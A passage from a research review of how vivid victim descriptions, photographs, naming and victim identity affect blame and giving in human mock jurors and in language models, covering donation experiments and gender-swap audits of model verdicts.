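Photographs allow a cleaner test, because every juror can read the same description of the injuries while only some see the picture. Van Doorn and colleagues report that a 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and others found more guilty verdicts when jurors saw gruesome photographs than when they saw neutral ones. The effect was small, but it was larger when the comparison group saw no photographs.

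In one experiment, gruesome photographs raised the conviction rate sharply compared with no photographs, but barely compared with neutral ones. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, gave mock jurors a murder case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. The conviction rates were 41.2%, 38.2% and 8.8% respectively, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007). With 102 participants, about 34 in each group, those percentages correspond to 14, 13 and 3 votes to convict. The neutral photographs showed the crime scene, so they may have made the prosecution's story seem more convincing without showing any suffering.

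Gruesome photographs did raise convictions in a later experiment by Jessica Salerno, a psychologist who studies emotion in juries, but only when they were in colour. According to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*, all 193 participants read about the victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs, and some also saw gruesome photographs in either colour or black and white. A black-and-white picture of a wound gives a juror nearly the same information about the crime as a colour one, so this comparison is about as close as the literature comes to adding emotion without adding facts. Salerno found the same pattern in a second experiment with 354 people.

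Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments that tested which emotions explain the effect of gruesome evidence on judgments of guilt. They concluded that disgust explains it, because they gave more weight to three stronger studies that supported this explanation than to three weaker ones that did not. General negative feeling and sympathy for the victim did not explain the verdicts. Anger mattered in some studies, particularly when people directed it at the defendant rather than at the event.

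Disgust might change a verdict by changing how jurors interpret the defendant's conduct. The clearest example is a civil case in *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors’ Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020). Participants judged a lawsuit by a man who had lost a leg in a car accident and blamed the manufacturer of the guardrail that severed it. Everyone read a description of the injury, and some also saw an image of the severed leg. Those who saw the image felt more disgust. Jurors who felt more disgust agreed more with the plaintiff's other evidence and less with the defence's, even though none of that evidence concerned the injury. These opinions were in turn linked to finding the manufacturer liable.

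The image had no effect on damages, although in law a picture of an injury, like Doyle's cries, is usually relevant to damages and not to fault. Salerno and Phalen also cite an earlier civil experiment, closer to the Helen Doyle case, in which photographs of a girl bleeding from the head after being hit by a car increased findings of liability.

Nemeth (2002), in *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making*, found that very gruesome photographs led to more death sentences but did not change verdicts.

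Pictures of the victim alive are a better parallel to Doyle's husband and sons, because they convey who the person was rather than what happened to them. Research on donations suggests that such pictures should raise sympathy. However, *White Mock Jurors’ Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs* (Phalen, Salerno and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which pictures of the living victim, shown alone, changed neither jurors' emotions nor their judgments. The paper's own experiment presented a murder trial to 1,261 White participants and varied both the photographs and the victim's race. Adding pictures of the living woman to pictures of her body increased convictions through sympathy and empathy, but only when she was White. The pictures of her body increased convictions through anger and disgust when she was White or Latina, but not when she was Black. A study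 that uses only one kind of victim could therefore find a clear effect or none, and either result might not hold for other victims.

### Wording and trivial detail

Experiments that change only the wording are the closest precedent for a model that reads text without photographs, and they give the weakest results.

The 2006 experiment by Bright and Goodman-Delahunty also varied whether the verbal evidence included detailed descriptions of the wounds. These descriptions changed neither the jurors' emotions nor the conviction rate. The Wisconsin Law Journal calls the same researchers' 2004 experiment on gruesome verbal evidence less striking because the underlying facts varied too. In another Australian experiment, with 128 students, Thompson and Dennison (2004) wrote one version of the evidence with more adjectives, more specific terms and verbs that called up an image, which is almost exactly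 what vividness means in this report. Van Doorn and colleagues report that the students who read this graphic version felt more stressed, but not more anguished, disturbed or shocked, and that their stress didn't explain their verdicts.

This fits an older review of research on vividness in general. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson found little support for the idea that vivid information influences judgments more than dull information. The idea seems obvious partly because people remember vivid information and notice themselves paying attention to it, but they can do both without changing their minds.

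Detail can also influence jurors by making a witness more believable. Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus gave mock jurors conflicting eyewitness accounts and varied how detailed each was. More detailed testimony from a prosecution witness affected judgments of guilt, and some jurors explained that a witness who remembered trivial things must also remember the culprit well. This inference is doubtful, because Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites a study in which witnesses who identified the right person remembered peripheral details less accurately. It also reports that the effect of detail is unreliable, since Bell and Jones (1994) found no significant influence of minor details on judgments of honesty in four studies.

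Nobody disputes what happened in the cyclist case, so the reader doesn't have to decide whether a witness is telling the truth. In an abuse report or a claim for damages, the reader often has only one person's word. An account that mentions details like the shopping and the boys' names may then seem more truthful, and the reader may find against the driver without feeling more sympathy. A researcher who wants to isolate vividness should therefore present the facts as undisputed in both versions.

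### Worse outcomes

Jennifer Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis of experiments on severity of harm and responsibility found that people on average hold someone more responsible for an accident or other misfortune when the outcome is severe than when it is minor. This is the red-light comparison from Justice White's dissent, except that the participants judged responsibility and not only punishment.

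A vivid description could therefore raise blame by making an injury seem worse, but a plain one doesn't necessarily make people assume that the harm was minor. Skorinko and colleagues cite a robbery experiment by Nadler and Rose (2003), in which a statement describing severe emotional harm led to harsher sentences than one describing mild harm, but made no difference compared with no statement. Mock jurors seem to have assumed that a robbery victim would suffer badly, and they gave lighter sentences only when told that this one had recovered fairly well. Anyone comparing a plain and a vivid version should find out what readers of the plain version imagine, because vivid details add little if those readers already picture a frightened woman in great pain.

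### When attention to the victim helps the accused

The experiments described so far tested for extra blame or punishment of the accused. Others suggest that drawing attention to the victim can have the opposite effect.

Laura Niemi and Liane Young (2016) varied whether the victim or the perpetrator was the subject of most sentences in short accounts of sexual assault, while keeping the events the same. People held the victim more responsible when the sentences were about the victim than when they were about the perpetrator. The change in grammar made the victim more salient without adding emotional wording. In the cyclist case, the equivalent change would be from "the driver hit Doyle" to "Doyle was riding across the junction when the collision happened".

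Emotional statements can also make victims of less severe crimes seem less credible, according to research by Lens and others (2016) cited by Skorinko and colleagues. Skorinko and colleagues also found that people who imagined themselves as the defendant rated the defendant's culpability lower, at 6.20 instead of 6.62, even though everyone had read statements from the victim's family.

Calling someone a "victim" is enough on its own to increase support for them. In *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 2,941 people, who read invented news reports that called the accuser, the accused or neither the victim. The outcome was a support score from 0 to 6. In most of the experiments, the score combined empathy for a person, belief in their story, how much harm they had suffered and how responsible they were,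 so it measures something broader than blame.

In one experiment, people read a report in which a female student accused a male student of sexual assault. Calling him a victim of false allegations raised his support score from 2.35 to 2.77, an effect size of 0.3. It made no difference whether he or a friend used the label. Calling her the victim didn't increase her support compared with the neutral report, perhaps because readers already saw her that way. When the researchers reversed the sexes, calling the male accuser a victim lowered support for the accused woman from 2.90 to 2.54.

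The effects were strongest among people who later said the victim wording had influenced them. These people made up 37% of those who saw a label in the first experiment and 44% in the second. Flusberg and colleagues think these readers treated the label as information because they assumed a reporter would have a reason for using it, which would explain the effects without appealing to emotion.

The reversed-sex experiment also compared sparse and rich accounts of the assault. The amount of detail had no significant effect on support for either person. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vividness, because the rich account added facts that favoured each side, and their effects could have cancelled out. The rich account described how the accused allegedly pinned the man to a bed, but it also reported that the man had waited six months to complain and that both had been drunk.

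### Why the findings differ

The largest differences appear when researchers compare a whole statement with no statement, as Paternoster and Deise did. The statement gives jurors new facts about the harm, but it also adds another person on the screen and strong emotion. Experiments that change fewer things at once tend to find smaller differences. Sad statements didn't increase death sentences, and gruesome wording didn't increase convictions. The main exceptions are colour photographs and angry statements, in which the speaker condemns the defendant as well as describing the loss. A good part of the 45-point gap in the capital trial probably came from what people learned about the family, although nobody has separated the effect of that information from the effect of vividness in that case.

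Van Doorn and colleagues cite Alicke's argument that emotion influences blame more when the evidence is ambiguous. The robbery experiment fits this, since its verdict was in doubt and shifted a lot, while the blame ratings of convicted murderers hardly moved. But Schweitzer and colleagues varied the strength of the mitigating evidence and found that the angry statement had much the same effect either way. Close cases are a sensible place to look for an effect, but the human evidence doesn't establish that clear-cut cases don't show it too.

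Small samples are another reason the results are inconsistent. Most of the gruesome-evidence experiments that van Doorn and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 50 people in each condition, and many used students. With groups that small, an effect reaches significance only if it is large or chance has inflated it, so published effects tend to be too big and repeat studies often fail to find them.

Mock jurors also face no real consequences, and they usually answer a questionnaire alone, whereas real jurors argue with each other before they decide. Van Doorn and colleagues think that discussion could weaken the influence of emotion by making people give reasons, or leave it unchanged if jurors hold on to their first impressions. They also suspect that real gruesome evidence has a stronger emotional impact than the laboratory version. These differences are serious problems for predicting what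 a jury will do, but they matter less for a comparison with a language model judge, which typically reads a file once and answers without discussion.

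## Named victims and personal stories in language model decisions

In the most extensive experiments on how language models respond to personal detail about a victim, the models were asked to donate money rather than to judge anybody. The experiments tested for the identifiable victim effect, which is the tendency to give more help to one specific person than to a statistical group in equal need. Models that favour a named child over a statistic might also favour Helen Doyle over "a cyclist", but that inference has several weak points. The first is that the effect is much less well established in people than its fame suggests.

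### Donations by people

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) is the classic demonstration that people give more in response to an individual victim than to statistics. The researchers paid 121 people at a university $5 each for a short survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics about hunger in southern Africa and Ethiopia. Others showed a photograph of a little girl with a short description of her. People gave an average of $2.83 in response to the letter about the girl and $1.17 in response to the statistics, an effect size (Cohen's d) of more than 0.8.

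Those averages come from people who received only the letter. The rest first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave an average of $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics, so the lesson nearly closed the gap by reducing donations to the girl. In later experiments, donations to her also fell when the letter added the statistics to her story, and when people did arithmetic beforehand instead of answering questions about their feelings. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an identified victim without increasing sympathy for victims described by statistics. But in the first experiment, people who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics.

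The two letters differ in several ways. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, had listed four of them. People hear vivid details about an identified victim, know the harm is certain, can save everyone at risk (one out of one), and decide after the event rather than before it. In their experiments, the share of the group that people could save mattered most, and the evidence that vividness mattered was weak.

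Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, did not describe the victims at all. Half of the students kept $10 and half lost it, and those who kept it could share it with a student who had lost it. They gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the other student's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it. They learned nothing else about the recipient, so identifying a victim can increase help even without a vivid description.

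Both versions of the cyclist case are about one specific person whom a driver has already injured, so they don't differ in most of the ways that the girl differs from the statistics, including the number of victims.

The effect is also small on average. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 studies in *The identifiable victim effect* and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, or a d of about 0.10. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims and in studies with features such as a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need. Maier and colleagues later repeated the 2006 research with hypothetical donations and found no effect. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Erlandsson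 (2021) ran ten studies with 9,187 people in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* and found no preference for saving fewer identified lives over a larger number of statistical ones.

### Sixteen models and five dollars

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) gave the donation choice to 16 models from nine developers, in ten experiments that produced 51,955 valid answers. The donations were hypothetical. The main prompt told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole-dollar amount to Save the Children. The prompt then presented either the statistics or a paragraph about one child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing severe hunger.

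In the first experiment, the models gave $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 when shown statistics. The 27-cent difference is an effect size of d = 0.223, about twice what Lee and Feeley reported.

That estimate is less precise than one would expect from the number of trials. Raiyan ran each model at two temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words). An appendix reports a d of 0.24 at the lower temperature and 0.10 at the higher one, which accounted for three quarters of the trials in that experiment. Weighted by number of trials, the average is only about 0.13. Raiyan says the pooled results give each model equal weight, which may explain the difference from the pooled estimate, but then whether the effect is larger than in people depends on the weighting. The trials also repeat a few texts many times, so they provide much less information than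 the same number of human participants would.

The models differed from each other far more than the average suggests. Half of them appear in the table.

| Model | Named child | Statistics | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
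| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small instruction-tuned Llama showed a ceiling effect, giving $5 every time. Without those two, the pooled d rises to 0.265. Claude Opus 4.6's answers hardly varied, so a difference of only 5 cents gave it a d of −0.30.

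Several of the individual figures are fragile. The largest, for Kimi K2.5, is based on 35 trials. GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at the lower temperature (d of 0.44) and the statistics at the higher one (−1.57), while GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse, going from −0.39 to 2.64. Calling either model biased for or against named victims would be misleading without stating the settings used.

Raiyan also argues that training models to please people strengthens the effect. The paper compares two versions of Llama 3 70B: a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned one, which was trained further to follow requests and give answers that people like. The effect size, d, is 0.47 for the base model and 1.38 for the tuned one, but this is mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less. The difference in the amount given between the named child and the statistics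 is 86 cents for the base model and 99 cents for the tuned one. The same comparison for the smaller Llama is uninformative, since the tuned version always gave $5 and the base version often failed to answer in the required format. Raiyan accepts that base and tuned models can differ in other ways too, and a 13-cent change in one pair of models is weak evidence for a general claim about training.

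### One child, described more and more fully

The contrast between Rokia and the statistics changes the number of victims along with the amount of detail, and the number matters by itself. When Raiyan varied it from one child to three million, the average donation fell from $3.29 to $2.38. (Even the plain one-child version gave a name, so this comparison isn't perfectly clean either.)

The size of the effect also depends on the texts used. In an experiment on cultural distance, the models gave $4.08 to a sick girl from Appalachia and $2.88 in response to statistics about the same region. The figures for Mali were $3.80 and $2.80. These gaps correspond to effect sizes (d) of 1.26 and 0.99, about five times the headline figure. But the prompt invited donations towards "the medical treatment described below", and the statistics didn't describe any treatment, so some of the gap probably has nothing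 to do with sympathy for an identified child.

The experiment closest to the cyclist case described one victim in six increasingly detailed versions. The first mentioned only somebody in need. The second gave an age, seven, and the next three added in turn that the child was a girl, that her name was Rokia and that she came from Bamako in Mali. The sixth told a full story about her.

Adding the age raised the average donation by 38 cents, the largest single increase. The average then fell to $3.27 as the description gained a gender, a name and a place, and rose to $3.62 with the full story. Since $3.27 was the lowest of the six averages, the version with only an age must have averaged at least $3.65, so the full story brought in no more money than "a 7-year-old child" did.

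Some of these steps test vividness better than others. A young child is more vulnerable than an unspecified person, which is a sensible reason to give more, and Raiyan acknowledges that age and gender may both work this way. The name and the place are much closer to pure vividness, because they give almost no information about how badly the child needs help, and donations went down when they appeared. The full story includes vivid details, such as Rokia's braids and the water she used to carry from the well with her mother. It also includes a fact about severity, that she weighs only 28 pounds, far below what is healthy at her age. The 35-cent rise at the last step could therefore come from the vivid details, her weight or both.

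Raiyan calls the dip in the middle "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes a child seem like a database entry until a story makes her seem like a person again. The experiment didn't test that explanation. The averages also combine models that behave very differently, so the dip may not occur in any particular model.

A related experiment compared one child with eight, at four levels of detail. A single unidentified child received $3.33 and a single child with a full story received $3.59, a difference of 26 cents (d = 0.25). This may be the paper's most useful result on vividness, because the victim is one sick child in both versions, although the weight is again part of the story. The same change raised donations to a group of eight from $3.13 to $3.59, the same amount the single child received. In the human experiments by Kogut and Ritov that Raiyan was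 following, identification had increased giving only for single victims.

Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues (2026), in *The power of victim narrative*, asked human participants whether they supported bills of the kind that legislators name after a victim. They varied the name and the story separately, and only the story increased support. Petrova (2026), in *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims*, reports that this experiment had 365 students. In an earlier experiment, 194 adults read a bill requiring drug and alcohol monitoring for people on parole. Nearly 80% of those who also read about a teenager killed in a collision with an intoxicated driver supported the bill, compared with about 60% of those who read only the bill.

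A story like that also helps readers understand what a law is for, which accounts for part of the extra support. In the first of the three experiments, on solitary confinement for young people, some participants who read only the legal text opposed the bill because they thought it promoted the practice, but nobody who read the victim's story made that mistake.

Together, the model and human results suggest that replacing "a cyclist" with "Helen Doyle" would have little effect on blame by itself. If the vivid version has an effect, it is more likely to come from the details about her family and the scene on the road than from her name.

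### Lessons, reasoning and comparison

Raiyan gave the models the same lesson about the effect that Small and colleagues had given people. The lesson left donations to the named child unchanged and reduced donations in response to the statistics by 18 cents, so the gap widened from 36 cents to 54. The one exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which gave less to the named child after the lesson and no less in response to the statistics. In people, the lesson had closed the gap by reducing donations to the girl, so the models showed the reverse pattern, although Raiyan calls the result a close replication. Total giving fell in both studies. A summary table in Raiyan's paper shows the effect shrinking after the lesson, from a d of 0.35 to 0.19, which doesn't fit the experiment's figures.

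The models favoured identifiable victims even though they recognised this effect about 94% of the time when asked. Telling them that the preference is irrational and that they should be consistent didn't help much. The effect size (d) was still 0.27 with that prompt, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 for two prompts that only described the effect.

Step-by-step reasoning, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, had a larger effect. The direction of that effect depended on what the prompt asked the model to think about.

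| What the prompt asked for | Named child | Statistics | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| General reasoning about the situation and the donation | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning about cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

General reasoning nearly tripled the effect. Reasoning about cost-effectiveness removed it, mostly by raising donations in response to the statistics by 40 cents, without reducing donations to the child. In the human experiments, by contrast, deliberation made people consistent by leading them to give less to the child.

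These averages again hide large differences between models. With general reasoning, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B had an absurdly large d of 6.37 because it gave the named child $5 almost every time. For GPT-OSS-20B, the effect was reversed, with a d of −1.10.

Raiyan attributes the increase to a model reasoning step by step and writing one sympathetic sentence after another, each pushing the next further in the same direction. This is a plausible hypothesis, but Raiyan did not analyse the reasoning that the models wrote, and says that somebody should.

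The prompts suggest a more ordinary explanation. The instruction for general reasoning was to consider the impact of the donation and the most effective use of the money. The paragraph about Rokia includes a promise that a gift will change her life, and it mentions food, education and medical care. The statistics show an enormous need but not what a donation would achieve. A model following the instruction could reasonably prefer the paragraph about Rokia because it describes the impact of a gift. Reading the model's reasoning would help to decide between these explanations, as would repeating the experiment with the same promise in both texts.

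Raiyan borrowed from the human research in two more experiments. When the models first gave one-word emotional responses to things like "baby" and "home", they donated $3.35 to the named child, compared with $2.84 when they first solved arithmetic problems. The choice of task barely affected donations in the statistical condition.

The other experiment showed the models the child and the statistics side by side. Raiyan counts this among the methods that work because the effect size d fell from 0.14 to 0.07, but the 0.07 figure compares the child alone with the combined condition, not with the statistics. When the models had to divide $5 between the two causes, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the general fund $1.28, and kept the rest. That gap is larger than when the models saw the causes separately.

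Raiyan also asked the models to rate their own distress and sympathy, and calculated that these ratings accounted for about a third of the effect of identifying the victim, mostly through distress. But the answer format required the donation before the ratings, so a model that had just given $5 may have produced ratings to match.

### From giving to blame

For the effect to extend to the driver in the cyclist case, a model would have to respond more strongly to Doyle and then also judge the driver's glance in the mirror more harshly. Raiyan's experiments address only the first step, because a donation doesn't need a wrongdoer. There is some evidence that the second step doesn't automatically follow, because sympathy and blame can change separately. In the parole experiment by Reed and colleagues, the victim's story increased sympathy, but Petrova reports that it didn't change how people viewed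 the offenders' humanity. In the robbery experiment by Skorinko and colleagues, guilty verdicts increased but empathy for the victim didn't.

The two tasks also differ in how much they constrain the answer. There is no correct amount to give to Rokia, so even a small effect of the description can lead a model to give $4 instead of $3 without breaking any rule. Whether the driver was careless depends on a standard that the model can apply to the facts, so the description might matter less, at least when the facts are clear.

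Choosing a donation is more like awarding damages than finding fault, because both involve setting a sum of money for someone who has suffered. Raiyan's results are therefore a better guide to whether a model would award Doyle higher damages than to whether it would find the driver at fault. However, someone else would pay the damages, while the models were spending an imaginary $5 of their own.

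Blame also depends on the victim's own conduct. Lee and Feeley found the effect in humans most reliable in studies with features such as a victim who bore little responsibility for the need. A starving seven-year-old bears none, but a cyclist may have ignored a signal or ridden without lights. Detail about the accused could matter as well. Small and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones and punished them more, so a vivid account of the driver might increase the punishment as much as a vivid account of Doyle.

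The prompts also make it harder to apply these results to models used as judges. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt described the model as a participant in a behavioural economics study and instructed it to answer "as a person would". A model given that role may be reproducing published findings about people from its training data. A platform that uses a model to review abuse reports would give it very different instructions. The first experiment included trials without an assigned role, but its headline result combines them with the other trials.

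No study published since April 2026 appears to have repeated Raiyan's design with blame or punishment as the outcome. The closest is *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), in which four models decided who was in the wrong in personal disputes. It varied people's gender but not how vividly the text described them. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) measured how severe simulated jurors' decisions were, but it varied whether they heard from the defendant.

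The six-step design would be easy to adapt. A researcher could start with "a cyclist", add Doyle's age, name, home town and family one at a time, keep the fracture and the five months of healing in every version, and ask whether the driver was at fault. If blame followed the same pattern as donations to a single child, the personal details together would add about 5 points on a 100-point scale, since 26 cents is about 5% of $5.

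## How the victim's identity changes a model's verdict

Several audits have asked models to judge an accused person while keeping the conduct the same and changing the victim's gender, ethnicity or wealth. Identity is different from vividness, since a plain statement like "the victim is female" can convey it. But a vivid description nearly always reveals identity, so these audits cover part of what such a description might do.

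### The gender of the person affected

The largest of these audits is *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, by Anika Sharma and colleagues. In social psychology, the "women-are-wonderful" effect is the finding that people tend to rate women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities. The researchers took 11,270 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge the narrator of a personal conflict. They kept only posts with one other person in the conflict and at least 70% agreement among users.

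GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female narrator and male or female other person. It was instructed to change only the words that mark gender, such as "boyfriend" or "she". Four models judged whether the narrator was at fault in each version. A verdict of "everyone is at fault" counted as blaming the narrator.

The models blamed female narrators a little less. Making the narrator a woman reduced the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Changing the other person's gender had a larger effect, even though nobody had asked the models to judge that person. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blaming the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2.

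| Model | Blame rate, other person a man | Blame rate, other person a woman | Net shift towards blame | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3% | 6% | 2.6% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 8.1% | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7% | 11% | 3.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 20% | 30% | 9.4% | 2.7 |

(The blame rates are for male narrators. The rates for female narrators are almost the same, and the net shift combines the two.)

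In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the rent and the debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three of the four blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Llama's answer to the boyfriend version described the refusal as a reasonable decision based on financial concerns, while its answer to the girlfriend version criticized him for putting "your own financial concerns over your girlfriend's educational goals". Either reason would look plausible by itself, so someone who read only one answer would have no reason to suspect that gender had affected it.

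The paper's overall figure for GPT-5 mini is smaller than the one in the table because it pools the two kinds of swap. Across 45,065 comparisons, 3,502 verdicts changed in a woman's favour and 1,326 changed against her, a net difference of 2,176, or 4.8% of the comparisons. Changes "in a woman's favour" include both less blame for a female narrator and more blame for a narrator whose conduct affected a woman, and only the second kind is relevant to how a victim's description affects the accused.

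In the 22,532 pairs that swapped the other person, 2,263 verdicts flipped towards blame and 447 away from it, a net shift of 8.1%. Swapping the narrator's gender changed 1,239 verdicts in favour of women and 879 against them, a net difference of only 1.6%.

Some of these flips are random. Sharma and colleagues ran each version of 150 posts five times, and about 7% to 10% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same text. It would therefore have flipped fairly often even if the wording had stayed the same. But random flips should go both ways about equally, so they might explain the 447 flips away from blame and a similar number towards it, but not the other 1,816 towards it.

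Romantic couples are a more serious complication. Changing a man's boyfriend to a girlfriend also changes the couple from same-sex to different-sex, and a model could be reacting to that. Romantic partners made up 59% of the posts in which GPT-5 mini flipped towards blame when the other person became a woman, compared with 32% of those in which it never flipped. When the researchers excluded romantic and unclear relationships, the odds ratios for the remaining 6,855 posts ranged from about 2.1 to 4.2. The other person's gender still had an effect in these posts, but couples seem to account for a good deal of the size of the largest ratios.

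The rewriting was fairly reliable. In an audit of 50 rewritten posts, the other person had the intended gender in every post and the narrator did in 92%. A few failed swaps would make the narrator's gender look slightly less important than it is, but far too slightly to explain the gap between the two effects.

### Why a ninefold odds ratio gives an eight-point shift

The blame rate rises from 14% to 23%, or from odds of about 0.16 to 0.30, which gives an odds ratio of 1.8. The odds ratio of 9.2 is higher because it comes from a regression that compares each post with itself and accounts for some narrators behaving much worse than others.

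If GPT-5 mini has a 10% chance of blaming a post's narrator when the other person is a man, the odds of blame are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 9.2 makes blame slightly more likely than not, so the swap can decide the verdict in a close case. If the chance of blame starts at 1 in 10,000, the same multiplication raises it to roughly 1 in 1,100, and the verdict will almost certainly stay the same.

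Most of the posts were clear-cut. According to the regression, GPT-5 mini's chance of blaming the narrator in a typical post about two men was about 1 in 17,000. Averaging over thousands of such posts makes a large effect in the few close ones look small.

This also explains why Qwen-32B has the smallest odds ratio in the table but the largest net shift. Its chance of blaming the narrator in a typical post was about 5%, so many more of its verdicts were close enough to the threshold for a small effect to change them. Ranking the models by odds ratio would make Qwen look like the fairest of the four, although its verdicts changed most often. DeepSeek had the opposite advantage because it cleared the narrator 96% of the time, which left little room for a woman's presence to reduce blame or for a man's presence to show much effect.

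The net shift is more useful to a platform that handles ordinary complaints, because it measures how far the overall rate of blame moves. For someone with a close case, such as the driver who glanced once in the mirror, the odds ratio is a better guide. The posts may understate the effect in close cases, because the researchers removed those that most divided Reddit users.

A flip towards blame isn't always a mistake. Among the posts where Llama blamed the narrator only when the other person was a woman, Reddit users had blamed the narrator 44% of the time, compared with 17% for posts where Llama never flipped. Llama was lenient overall, and making the other person a woman sometimes brought it closer to human opinion. The audit shows that a model applied two standards to the same conduct, but not which standard was right.

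### Ratings of sympathy, harm and protection

To see what else changed with the verdicts, Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the other person in 15% of the posts on seven scales from 1 to 10. When that person was changed to a woman, all seven average ratings moved in the same direction in every model.

| Rating of the other person | Change when that person became a woman |
|---|---|
| Sympathy | +0.42 to +0.50 |
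| Harm suffered | +0.29 to +0.47 |
| Need for protection | +0.31 to +0.52 |
| Vulnerability | +0.30 to +0.61 |
| Reasonableness | +0.29 to +0.49 |
| Responsibility for the conflict | −0.55 to −0.34 |
| Control over the situation | −0.22 to −0.15 |

These changes are small on a ten-point scale, and they appeared even where the verdict stayed the same. In posts where GPT-5 mini cleared a male narrator both times, its sympathy score for the other person rose by 0.41 points, compared with 0.69 in posts where the verdict flipped to blame. A model can evidently score one side higher on sympathy without blaming the other, at least when the case isn't close.

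Ratings of reasonableness, sympathy and harm best predicted a flip towards blame. In most of the models, a larger rise in any of these ratings was associated with higher odds of a flip. Ratings of the need for protection predicted flips consistently only in GPT-5 mini and Qwen-32B, so the explanation that models simply protect women fits two of the four models.

The ratings give some support to all three main routes from a description to a verdict. The higher harm ratings suggest that the models inferred a worse injury from the same events, and the sympathy ratings directly support a route through sympathy. The reasonableness ratings suggest that the models read the conflict differently, though these ratings concern the other person's behaviour, not the narrator's. The ratings don't establish a cause, because the models gave them in separate answers and a model that leans towards one party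 may rate that party higher on everything.

Reasonableness also matters more in these posts than it would in the cyclist case. Both people in a quarrel have done something, and the more reasonable one looks, the worse the other tends to look. Helen Doyle was riding in a cycle lane, so a model has little of her conduct to reinterpret unless somebody questions her riding. The posts also differ from an abuse report because the accused tells the whole story, so when the models became harsher, it was towards the person whose account they were reading.

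### Virtuous victims

People also tend to think better of someone's character after that person has been wronged. Jordan and Kouchaki described this "virtuous victim" effect in 2021. They proposed that it helps restore justice by giving others a reason to help the victim and punish whoever was responsible. If models reproduced the whole pattern, a sympathetic victim could lead to a harsher verdict.

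Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether models judge a person's character differently when she has been harmed. In the scenario, Lucia's classmate Ariana borrows her iPad during a study session, and either returns it or breaks it. Five models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on 9-point scales, and Liu combined the ratings into a single score.

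Lucia's behaviour is the same in both versions, so her score should be too. But it rose by 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) to 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) when her iPad got broken. The rise in the human research was 0.5 points, so four of the five models showed a larger effect than people did.

The differences between the models may be partly a ceiling effect. DeepSeek rated Lucia 8.2 out of 9 before anything happened to her, so its rating could rise by at most 0.8. Gemini started at 6.1. Liu ran each version ten times per model but reports only averages for these ratings, with no measure of spread. Repeating one scenario about a broken iPad can show whether a model rates Lucia consistently, but not whether it would treat other victims the same way.

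The ceiling is a bigger problem in Liu's second scenario, in which Alicia meets Michael at a party. Either the party ends normally, or Michael assaults her, or she agrees to intimacy, then wants to stop, and he assaults her. People thought better of Alicia after the assault, but much less so if she had consented at first. Liu reports that her earlier consent did not lower the models' judgments of her in this way.

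This apparent improvement on human judgment is uncertain because every usable answer about an assault was 9.0, the top of the scale. ChatGPT 5 Instant and DeepSeek had also given Alicia 9.0 when the party ended normally. The upper limit might have hidden a small penalty for consenting. Only the two ChatGPT models answered about both kinds of assault. The others refused at least one, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused both.

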